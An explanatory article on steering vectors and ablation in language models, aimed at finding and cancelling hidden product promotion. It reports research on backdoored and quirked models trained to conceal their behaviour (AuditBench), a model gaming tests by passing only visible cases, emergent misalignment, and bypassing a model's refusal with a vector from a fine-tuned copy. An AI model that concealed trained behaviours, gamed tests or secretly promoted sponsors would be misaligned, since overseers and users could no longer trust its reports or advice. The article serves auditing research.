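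However, the search enforced independence between the directions only at the last token of the prompt, so they could still interact while the model writes its answer. The search also optimised all the directions towards the same sample answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Finding several perpendicular vectors for promotion doesn't show that each is a separate cause. To test this, the experimenter has to ablate one vector, measure the component along each of the others in later layers, and then check whether ablating the vectors together reduces promotion more than ablating one alone.

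### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

Adding a vector can produce a behaviour even if the model never uses that vector when it behaves that way on its own. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites an extreme case from Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who reported in 2024 finding more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code.

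Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started from one vector that made a small Qwen model answer in Python instead of English. They then searched for vectors perpendicular to it, and to each other, that led to the same activations eight layers later. The model has 2,048 activations per token, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to each other. Roughly the first 800 they found worked, although a few made the model answer in other programming languages.

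Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that models may encode similar behaviours in several independent ways. That may be true, but a small model seems unlikely to have 800 separate representations of writing code. A simpler explanation is that the model has one or a few directions for writing code, and each of the 800 vectors overlaps slightly with them.

This is geometrically possible. The squared cosine similarities between one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors could each have a cosine similarity of up to 1/√800, or about 0.035, with the model's own coding direction. Adding a vector of length 20 would then move the activation by 0.7 along that direction, which might be enough.

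The new vectors were much longer than the original, around 20 compared with 7. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code. The average of several vectors also failed at first but worked once they scaled it up, as this explanation predicts. They judged most of the results by reading the outputs and did not check whether the model's activations extend along these vectors when it writes code without steering.

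An experimenter who optimises a vector to make a model advertise will probably succeed, and could then find hundreds more. To show that the model uses one of these vectors without steering, the experimenter would have to show that its activations have a large component along that vector when it promotes products unsteered, and that ablating the component reduces promotion. Difference-in-means vectors have an advantage here because they are computed from activations the model produced without steering.

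Even a vector that passes both tests isn't unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular components to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. This changed the vectors' effect on the output by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average, which researchers conventionally treat as negligible. Two teams could therefore find quite different promotion vectors that work about equally well.

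Two directions can counteract each other without being nearly opposite. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), a vector for a compliant persona reduced refusal even though its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. If the two vectors cancelled out, the similarity would be close to −1. The persona seems to influence refusal through later computation, and a salesman persona might influence promotion in the same way.

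### Eleven kinds of refusal

So far, "refusal" has mostly meant declining harmful requests, but models decline for other reasons too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal. Some involved hate speech, crime or professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Others involved requests with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat it as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?". One set contained harmless requests that sound dangerous.

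They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 on average. Directions for different kinds typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The differences between kinds are therefore too large to be sampling noise. Refusals based on safety or policy tended to resemble each other more than they resembled refusals based on missing information or abilities.

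The remaining similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 may come from the comparison data rather than a common refusal component, because ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, and this alone can make them similar. If a, b and c are three unrelated averages at equal distances from each other, they form an equilateral triangle, so the vectors from c to a and from c to b meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

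Steering provides better evidence that the directions have something in common. When Joad and colleagues added any of the eleven directions to Gemma's activations, the model refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. Without steering it refused 50%, because they had chosen the requests to produce that rate. They conclude that all the directions act as one control for how often the model refuses.

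The conclusion fits Gemma better than the other models. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, with refusal rates of 50% on harmful requests and 47% on harmless ones. In Llama, the same direction raised the rates only to 65% and 70%.

The directions differed more in the reasons the steered model gave. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person led to refusals that always cited the model's own limits ("I am a text-based AI"). With the direction from incomplete requests, 76% of answers treated the request as unclear, and the safety directions mostly produced ethical objections. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction from questions that treat the model as a person also produced ethical objections most often.

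Ablating the direction for one kind of refusal usually left most refusals in place when all kinds were tested together, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of kinds had a much broader effect. Joad and colleagues write that ablating a safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but in their test on all kinds together, it changed fewer than 15% of refusals in each model. These results are hard to reconcile because six of the eleven kinds concern safety or policy. The broad effect of the mixed direction is still good evidence that the kinds share a component.

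Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for that component. They found a small core of features active across all kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one or a few kinds, such as a feature for terse replies like "I don't understand". The direction for each kind of refusal seems to be a different mixture of the core and some specialised features.

### Refusals with matched controls

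The shared component also appears when each kind of refusal is compared with its own set of answerable questions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar questions for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, one question asks about something the model can't know, for instance because it doesn't exist, and another asks for something private or harmful. The other two are answerable versions of these, with nearly the same wording.

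Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A shared comparison set can't explain these similarities, so they are stronger evidence of a common component than those among the eleven kinds. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95 with the direction halfway between them. These higher figures follow from the first ones and aren't further evidence. If two directions have cosine similarity c, each has a similarity of √((1 + c)/2) with the direction halfway between them, which is 0.71 even when the two are perpendicular.

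Probes trained to detect safety refusals identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on refusals for lack of knowledge identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If kinds of promotion are related in this way, it matters which kind a probe is trained on. A probe trained on sponsored flights might detect an unprompted mention of a payday lender, even if a probe trained on lenders fails to detect sponsored flights.

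The refusal direction can also depend on the language of the request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the direction for Belarusian closely matches the English one, while the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, is nearly perpendicular to it at the same layer. The Bashkir signal was strongest at a different layer. Removing a promotion vector computed from English conversations might therefore leave promotion in Bashkir intact, and comparing that vector with one from Belarusian conversations wouldn't reveal the problem.

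Given these findings, the claim that "refusal is one direction" still partly holds. One direction can be enough to control whether a model refuses in a given set of tests, and the claim is a reasonable summary of that result. But other directions can also control refusal, and different kinds of refusal have different directions, so the claim is misleading as a description of how models represent refusal.

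### A neutral point other than zero

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* revises the original account without adding more directions. Because zero can be an unusual value for the component along the refusal direction r, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose reset it instead to its average value when the behaviour is absent. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant is what ordinary ablation leaves out. If m is the average activation without the behaviour, the corrected edit is

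x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

In the three-number example, ordinary ablation turned (2, 1, 2) into (0.8, −0.6, 2). If activations without promotion average 1.5 units along r, the corrected edit gives (1.7, 0.6, 2) instead.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose tested this on ten models. The model that produced nonsense under ordinary ablation, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, wrote coherent text again with the correction. They could also set the activation's component along r by adding a multiple of the difference in means to x′. The same setting produced similar refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, whereas the effect of ordinary steering depended more on the request. Control was still imperfect, and some models were hard to steer with any method. Replacing the projection with LEACE did not improve the results and often made them worse.

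A related problem can make ablation too weak. Dang and Ngo (2026) report in *Centered Ablation* that after an ablation at a single point in the network, Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. They attribute this to an overlap between the refusal direction and a component that nearly all of the model's activations share.

For promotion, m should come from good recommendations, including some that name the sponsor because its product is the best choice. If m came from conversations without products, the corrected edit could move the model away from recommending anything.

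### Praise, omission and unprompted mentions

A model can promote a sponsor's running shoes by praising them too warmly, by leaving out a competitor's better pair, or by bringing them up when the user asked about knee pain. Nobody has measured whether these behaviours correspond to the same direction in the model's activations. The experiments on refusal make it plausible that the behaviours share a component but that each also has components of its own.

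Suppose the activations for praise, omission and unprompted mentions are s + t₁, s + t₂ and s + t₃. Here s is the shared part, the t's are specific to each behaviour, and all four vectors are perpendicular and of length one. The directions for any two of the behaviours then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An experimenter who ablates the direction for praise changes the activation for omission from s + t₂ to

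½s + t₂ − ½t₁

Half the shared part remains, and the part specific to omission is intact. If the experimenter instead computes one direction from equal numbers of all three behaviours and ablates that, the activation becomes

⅔t₂ − ⅓t₁ − ⅓t₃

The shared part is gone, which would explain why a direction from mixed examples has a broader effect. But two thirds of the part specific to omission remains, which could be enough for the model to keep leaving out competitors. Ablating all three directions would remove everything in this example, but it would be a larger edit.

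Measuring the real overlap requires a separate matched comparison for each behaviour, because a shared set of neutral answers could by itself produce a similarity of 0.5. For praise, the experimenter can compare warm and neutral descriptions of the sponsor's product that state the same facts. For unprompted mentions, the experimenter can compare answers to the same question with and without the mention.

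Omission of a competitor is harder to locate because it doesn't happen at a particular token. Refusals usually show in the first few words of an answer, which probably helps explain why their directions are comparatively easy to find. One option for omission is to record the activations at the end of each item in a list of products, where the model either names the competitor next or moves on without it.

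Each ablation then requires measuring all three behaviours separately. In the experiments on refusal, directions that produced similar refusal rates led to different kinds of answers, and a single score for promotion could hide a similar difference. Omission would be measured by comparing which competitors the model names when there is a sponsor and when there isn't.

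## Character traits such as flattery

A promotional tone can affect every sentence of an answer, so promotion is more like a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter, than like a refusal. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that produces a direction for a trait from a description in ordinary language, so the method needs little adapting to search for promotion.

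### From a description to a vector

The researcher gives a language model the name of a trait and a short description of it. The language model writes opposed system prompts, such as instructions to flatter the user and instructions to be candid, along with questions whose answers could show the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another language model scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. The researcher can then discard answers that didn't follow their prompt, which leaves one set of answers with the trait and one without it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compute the persona vector as the difference between the two sets' mean activations, averaging over all the tokens of each answer instead of using a single token.

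Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding these vectors to the models' activations produced the traits. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* shows a model with the hallucination vector inventing a recipe for Martian soup.

They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, and measured how far the average activation moved along each vector:

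shift = r·(mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before)

The larger the shift, the more strongly the model tended to express the trait afterwards. This was true even of unintended changes. For example, training on maths questions with wrong answers made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. But when a dataset raises all three traits together, a vector for one will also track the other two. A promotion vector could therefore track the effects of fine-tuning closely while measuring some broader change in the model.

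Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reversed the changes but also made the models less capable. For example, in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts newer than its original training data, each phrased in 20 ways. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting enough of the hallucination vector to return hallucination to its original level cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell substantially.

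### Adding the trait during training

Chen and colleagues found a less damaging method, preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains and takes it away afterwards. Suppose a model's pushiness is just its activation along r, which is 0 before fine-tuning, and the training examples call for a pushiness of 5. If the experimenter adds an amount a of the vector, training minimises

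(r·x + a − 5)²

Without steering, the model learns to make r·x equal 5. With steering at a = 5, the loss is zero, so training changes nothing, and pushiness returns to 0 when the experimenter removes the vector. With a = 3, the model still learns a pushiness of 2. With a = 7, it learns −2 and ends up less pushy than it started.

In the experiment with new facts, preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level, left accuracy on the facts at 79%, and didn't lower MMLU scores. Chen and Arditi also tried the method on harmless medical data that didn't teach the model any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, which looks like the overshoot in the example. A model that overshoots on promotion might avoid recommending a sponsor's shoes even when they are the best pair.

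*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering independently and found less favourable results. The study fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, this raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest preventative steering tested.

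| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Most of the trait remained in five of the six cases. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer. The datasets also differed, and each of these figures comes from a single training run.

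MMLU scores stayed nearly constant in these tests, but refusal rates changed. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B trained on the hallucination data complied 72.3% of the time without steering and 4.4% with it. The hallucination vector therefore affected refusal much more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues think that the training data had weakened refusal and that steering mostly prevented this. Steering can also weaken refusal, as when the sycophancy vector raised Llama's compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%. Anyone using a promotion vector this way would need to test refusals as well as general ability.

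### Ablating the concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes the directions for an unwanted concept from a model's activations throughout training, but not afterwards. Casademunt and colleagues reported that it reduced the broad misbehaviour models learn from narrow training data by about a factor of ten, and that the models still learned the task.

One reason ablating r during training can work is that making the model pushier along r no longer reduces the loss. In the example above, ablation fixes r·x at 0, so the loss is 25 whatever the model does along r. Training changes the weights only in ways that reduce the loss, so nothing drives it to increase pushiness along r. The model may still learn to be pushy along another direction, and that pushiness would remain after training.

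The other reason is that zero may not be neutral. Chen and colleagues suggested that the original model's activations have negative components along the evil and sycophancy vectors. If a component is usually −1.5, ablation sets it to zero, which is the same as adding 1.5 and so acts as a mild form of preventative steering.

Casademunt's team later tried to separate the two effects in the two models they studied. They first ablated the activations but let training adjust the weights as if they hadn't. This worked almost as well as the full method in one model but didn't reduce misbehaviour at all in the other. In the second model, blocking only the training signal along the directions recovered most of the benefit. Each explanation therefore seems to be right for one of the models, and nobody knows why the models differ.

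*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with concept ablation in nine experiments on five families of models. The training data in each experiment taught one wanted and one unwanted trait, and a good method had to keep the first and suppress the second. On average, preventative steering gave the better trade-off. The paper's own method did better still, although the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. This method first trains an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait. The adapter stays attached while the model learns the task, and the experimenter then discards it.

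One of the wanted traits was selling products. An experimenter could instead try to suppress selling while keeping accurate product knowledge.

Neither method edits the finished model's activations, which is probably why the model loses less ability than it does when a direction is cancelled after training. But both methods only help someone who controls the training. A retailer fine-tuning an assistant on its own sales chats could use them to teach the model about the products without teaching it to pressure customers. Someone who downloads a model that already promotes products would have to edit it or train it again.

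### Fifty-three traits in two models

Evil and sycophancy may be unusually easy to steer. Zeng and colleagues made vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Nineteen were general, such as humour, charisma and agreeableness, and the rest concerned how a model behaves as a therapist, a primary school teacher or an agent carrying out tasks.

A trait counted as natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and adding the vector raised the score by no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. It was intractable if its score started below 70 and barely rose, or if the model did not produce the examples needed to compute a vector.

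| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (without "evil") | 29 | 18 | 5 |

All nine traits for agents, including resourcefulness and curiosity, were natural in both models. Most of the traits for teachers, such as patience and gentleness, were also natural in both. The traits that rose most were exaggerated or undesirable. Hyperbole rose most in both models, and the top five also included hallucination in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b.

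Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers. They instead took the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model. The original's evil score then reached 62 at the best setting, although individual answers varied widely. If a model refused to play a dishonest salesman, an experimenter could take a promotion vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model.

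The audit provides much less evidence about removing traits than about producing them. Zeng and colleagues did not test subtraction systematically and had no random vectors for comparison. A natural trait can also look resistant simply because it already scores near the top of the scale, since a score of 95 can't rise by 10 points. Promotion might well be a natural trait in a model trained to promote products, and then only subtraction or ablation could show whether the vector matters.

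They also added vectors to Qwen3-8B in pairs, covering all 171 combinations of the 19 general traits. Both traits appeared in 64 cases, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 each was more than 20 points weaker than it was alone. All 40 involved two steerable traits. An experimenter who applies two vectors at once to reduce promotion and sycophancy can't assume that their effects will add up.

### Capping instead of zeroing

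Most conversations with a shopping assistant involve some enthusiasm and some agreement, so an edit that sets both traits to zero would change most conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler edit that acts only when an activation leaves its normal range.

Researchers told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. To get the Assistant Axis, they took the average activation when a model answers as the normal assistant and subtracted the average over the roles. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models harder to talk into harmful personas, while steering far in the other direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Adding the dishonest car salesman vector in the forum experiment similarly led to melodrama on most subjects, so that vector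 may have partly measured distance from the normal assistant.

With v as the axis at length one and τ as the cap, the edit is

h′ = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the activation h extends at least τ along the axis, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise, the edit raises h's component along the axis to τ. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded, close to the average for the normal assistant, and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

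They tested it on prompts that use a persona to make a model answer harmful questions. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these prompts had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave between a quarter and just over a third of the answers harmful. The reduction may also be somewhat overstated, because they chose the layers and the cap based on results from the same kind of prompt.

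For promotion, the experimenter would want an upper limit instead:

x′ = x − r·max(r·x − τ, 0)

Suppose honest recommendations extend up to 1.5 units along r, and τ is set to 1.5. For the activation (2, 1, 2) from the three-number example, the cap gives the same result as the affine correction, (1.7, 0.6, 2). But the cap doesn't change an activation that extends only 1 unit along r, whereas the affine correction would raise that component to 1.5 and ablation would set it to 0. A cap therefore leaves most honest answers unchanged, but it doesn't affect promotion that stays within the normal range, such as a calm recommendation of the more expensive flight.

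The Assistant Axis itself probably wouldn't help much in the flight example. A model that follows a system prompt's suggestion to recommend a sponsor is still behaving as a polite assistant. The consultant role, which also involves making recommendations, sits near the Assistant end of the axis.

### One direction for many kinds of misbehaviour

In 2025 researchers also found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Promotion might spread in the same way, so that a model trained to promote one brand of shoe starts promoting any product it can.

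Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, computed a difference-in-means direction from the misaligned and normal answers of models trained on bad advice. Directions from models trained on different bad advice mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and ablating one model's direction in other models reduced their misbehaviour. This is encouraging for the prospect of reusing a single vector. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, describe a representation of general misalignment that could help to monitor and reduce it.

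Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the transfer has limits. The medical, financial and sports datasets in the earlier work all consist of people asking for advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Rewriting the medical dataset as computer code while keeping its content reduced the similarity between the old and new directions to 0.46 in Qwen2.5-32B.

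Before ablation, the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, so more than a quarter of the misbehaviour remained. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

It seems odd that removing a nearly perpendicular direction could more than triple misbehaviour. Perhaps zero was again the wrong neutral point, so the ablation pushed activations towards the misbehaviour it was meant to prevent. Or the ablation may have damaged something that normally restrains the model. A vector that stops one retailer's assistant from promoting products could make another retailer's assistant promote them more, even if both started from the same model.

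Misaligned models seem to share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the contributions of attention heads to the misalignment direction in separately fine-tuned models and found that three of the top five heads were in the same positions in every model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in models trained on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixtures. The same heads may therefore contribute to different behaviour in different models.

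Li and colleagues could also predict where the misbehaviour would appear by measuring how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations. The closer the question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told models to be evil in the system prompt, the correlation averaged only −0.08. If promotion works similarly, a model trained to sell running shoes would promote hiking boots more than payday loans, while an instruction to sell could increase promotion of all three. Tests of an ablation therefore need to include products close to the training data, where the behaviour is probably strongest.

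### Making a "promotes products" vector

An experimenter could start with a description such as "recommends the company's partner products even when another product would suit the user better". The pipeline would write some shopping questions and two system prompts, one with instructions to sell the partners' products and the other with instructions to give impartial advice. The experimenter would have a vector within a day or so, and adding it to the activations would very likely make the model sound like a salesman.

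Enthusiasm is again the most obvious confound, since a model told to sell will use more superlatives than one told to be impartial. Hyperbole responds so strongly to steering that even a modest amount of it in the vector could account for most of the visible effect. A judge asked to score "promotion" might give superlatives higher scores, in which case the problem wouldn't show up in the results.

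Averaging over the whole answer makes this worse. If an answer has 200 tokens and the preference for the sponsor shows in only five of them, its contribution to the average shrinks by a factor of 40. Enthusiasm is present throughout, so its contribution doesn't shrink. Averaging only over the tokens just before each product's name would reduce the imbalance.

Agreeableness is harder to separate from promotion, because a salesman flatters the customer and a model that follows a sponsorship instruction is also being agreeable towards the company. Lu and colleagues found that steering two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis made them describe themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. If a promotion vector contains much agreeableness, subtracting it could push the model away from its normal role as an assistant and make harmful answers more likely.

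Better prompts can remove part of both confounds. The experimenter could write four system prompts instead of two, asking for warm promotion, flat promotion, warm impartial advice and flat impartial advice. The vector would be

v = ½(warm promotion + flat promotion) − ½(warm advice + flat advice)

where each term is an average activation. Warmth appears equally on both sides and cancels, as long as its effect is the same whether or not the model is promoting something.

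The experimenter could also make separate vectors for hyperbole, charisma, agreeableness and sycophancy, all of which are in Zeng and colleagues' inventory, and remove any overlap with them from the promotion vector. For example, if the promotion vector is v = (3, 4, 0) and the enthusiasm direction is e = (1, 0, 0), then subtracting the overlap, v − e(e·v), leaves (0, 4, 0). But some flattery may be part of how a model promotes products, so removing the overlap could also remove part of the direction the experimenter wants to find.

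## Promotion trained into a model and hidden

To make a persona vector, an experimenter has to describe the trait, which requires knowing that the model has it. Someone who downloads a model may not know that its developer trained it to favour a brand. The prompt would contain no instruction revealing the preference, and the model may deny having it. Researchers have shown that such training works. In 2023, Shu and colleagues altered a model's training data so that the model mentioned a brand in its answers, and in 2024 *TuBA* tied a brand name to a trigger.

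An investigator has to find out what the model promotes before testing whether cancelling a direction stops the promotion. Researchers have made much more progress on the first task than on the second.

### Fifty-six models with hidden quirks

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional company's assistant, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, or quirks. One quirk is self-promotion, in which the assistant subtly favours itself, for example by summarising information in ways that make the assistant look good. An assistant is a product, so this is a kind of promotion. It is harder to measure than the promotion of sponsored flights because there is no competing product and the experimenter can't count choices.

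They taught each quirk in two ways. Some models trained on 6,000 conversations, half showing the quirk and half ordinary. Others trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 that described fictional evaluations uncovering the quirk, and this was enough to make them adopt it.

Many of the models then admitted their quirk when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. An automated interrogator collected confessions, and another language model rewrote the answers without them. The researchers trained half the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions. They also trained every model on more examples of its quirk, so that it would keep the quirk while learning to conceal it. The 14 quirks, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models, all of which still showed their quirk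 more strongly than the original Llama did.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it talked to the model and then made ten guesses about the quirk. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results across all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
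| The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| An honesty vector | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than chat.

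Self-promotion was one of the easy quirks to identify. It shows in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably found it through chat alone. If a developer trained a model to praise its own products this openly, an investigator probably wouldn't need a vector to notice.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change activations, including the honesty vector and sparse autoencoder features. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the models trained on documents and rewritten answers, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points in the models trained with KTO. The agent also didn't always interpret the evidence correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the visible tests. Autoencoder features for competitive programming problems appeared, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles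 and never tested for cheating. The agent might also ignore a feature for running shoes that kept appearing in conversations about tax returns, even though it would be a good clue to hidden promotion.

Steering with the honesty vector did harm because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. A model steered this way might falsely claim to have sponsors.

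### A better honesty vector

The original honesty vector came from a single pair of answers, one honest and one deceptive. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used 50 scenarios instead. In each one, the system prompt tells the model that it made a specific mistake earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in the last instruction, which is either to report truthfully or to deflect, and leaving out the mistake counts as dishonesty.

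They trained a linear probe on the average activations of the answers, which gave them a direction r and a threshold m between honest and dishonest. They then tried two edits, both of which change a token's activation x only if r·x is below m:

x′ = x + r(s − r·x)

x′ = x + 2a·r(m − r·x)

The first edit sets the component along r to a fixed target s in the honest range. The second reflects it across the threshold m if a = 1 and pushes it further if a is larger. Suppose r·x is 1, the threshold m is 2 and the target s is 5. The first edit raises the component to 5. The second raises it to 3 with a = 1, or to 9 with a = 4, the strength that worked best in Llama. Like the cap on the Assistant Axis, both edits change only tokens on the wrong side of the threshold, but they move those tokens past the threshold instead of just up to it.

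With these edits as a tool, the investigating agent found 83 to 91% of the quirks in the models trained on documents. Herbster and colleagues report 35 to 39% for the original honesty vector on the same models and 42 to 44% for chat alone. The baseline for the original vector is somewhat uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues' figures imply only about 29% in the models trained on documents and rewritten answers, but the improvement is large either way.

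Herbster and colleagues' AuditBench result is less impressive next to the best tool that doesn't use activations, which has the model continue plain text. With that tool, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the quirk in 86.6% of investigations of models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, and in 82.6% of investigations of models trained on documents and then with KTO. Models trained on documents are also easier to investigate than models that learned their quirk from conversations, which Herbster and colleagues' experiment did not cover. When models had learned from conversations and were then trained with KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

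It isn't clear which change made the honesty vector better. Herbster and colleagues credit both the new scenarios and the selective edits. They also steered at layer 26 instead of layer 40. And they computed the vector once, in the original Llama, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues computed a new one in every model they investigated. A model that has learned to conceal things may be a poor source for an honesty vector. If so, someone checking a model for hidden promotion should compute the vector in the version from before the suspicious training.

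These rates all measure how often the agent found out about the quirk, not whether the model stopped behaving that way. Another of Herbster and colleagues' experiments suggests that a model can be honest and still behave badly. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers misaligned and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering towards honesty raised that score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the original model's, but 20.8% to 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned.

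Promotion could survive honesty steering even more easily, since a model can promote a sponsor's flight without writing anything false. The vector might still make the model disclose the sponsorship, because the scenarios treated omission as dishonest. An investigator could switch the vector on, ask the model what it tends to recommend, and switch it off. Side effects matter less when the vector is used only temporarily. The first edit lowered Llama's MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%, which would be unacceptable in a shopping assistant but hardly matters when an investigator is questioning the model.

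Once the investigator knows what the model promotes, they can write contrast pairs and look for a direction in the usual way.

### Activations before and after training

An investigator who has both the suspicious model and the version it was trained from can look for a direction without knowing the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on the same 10,000 texts from the web and subtracted the activations:

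δ = mean(activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They did this at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, 20 to 80% of the 20 tokens that δ most resembled were related to the training data. Steering with δ also made the models write text like that data.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When they added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model responded with a "cozy cat coffee". In the same test, a model trained on risky financial advice responded with a pitch for high-growth stocks. None of the 33 models in the study promotes a brand, but training a model to favor a brand of shoes might well leave a similar trace.

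Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send the models five prompts. The agent identified at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to δ did so for only 39%. The method also worked when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before any chat training, which helps an investigator who can't get the exact model that was fine-tuned.

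They then came close to testing an ablation. With r as the unit vector along δ, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along r with the original model's component for the same token:

x′ = x_after + r(r·x_before − r·x_after)

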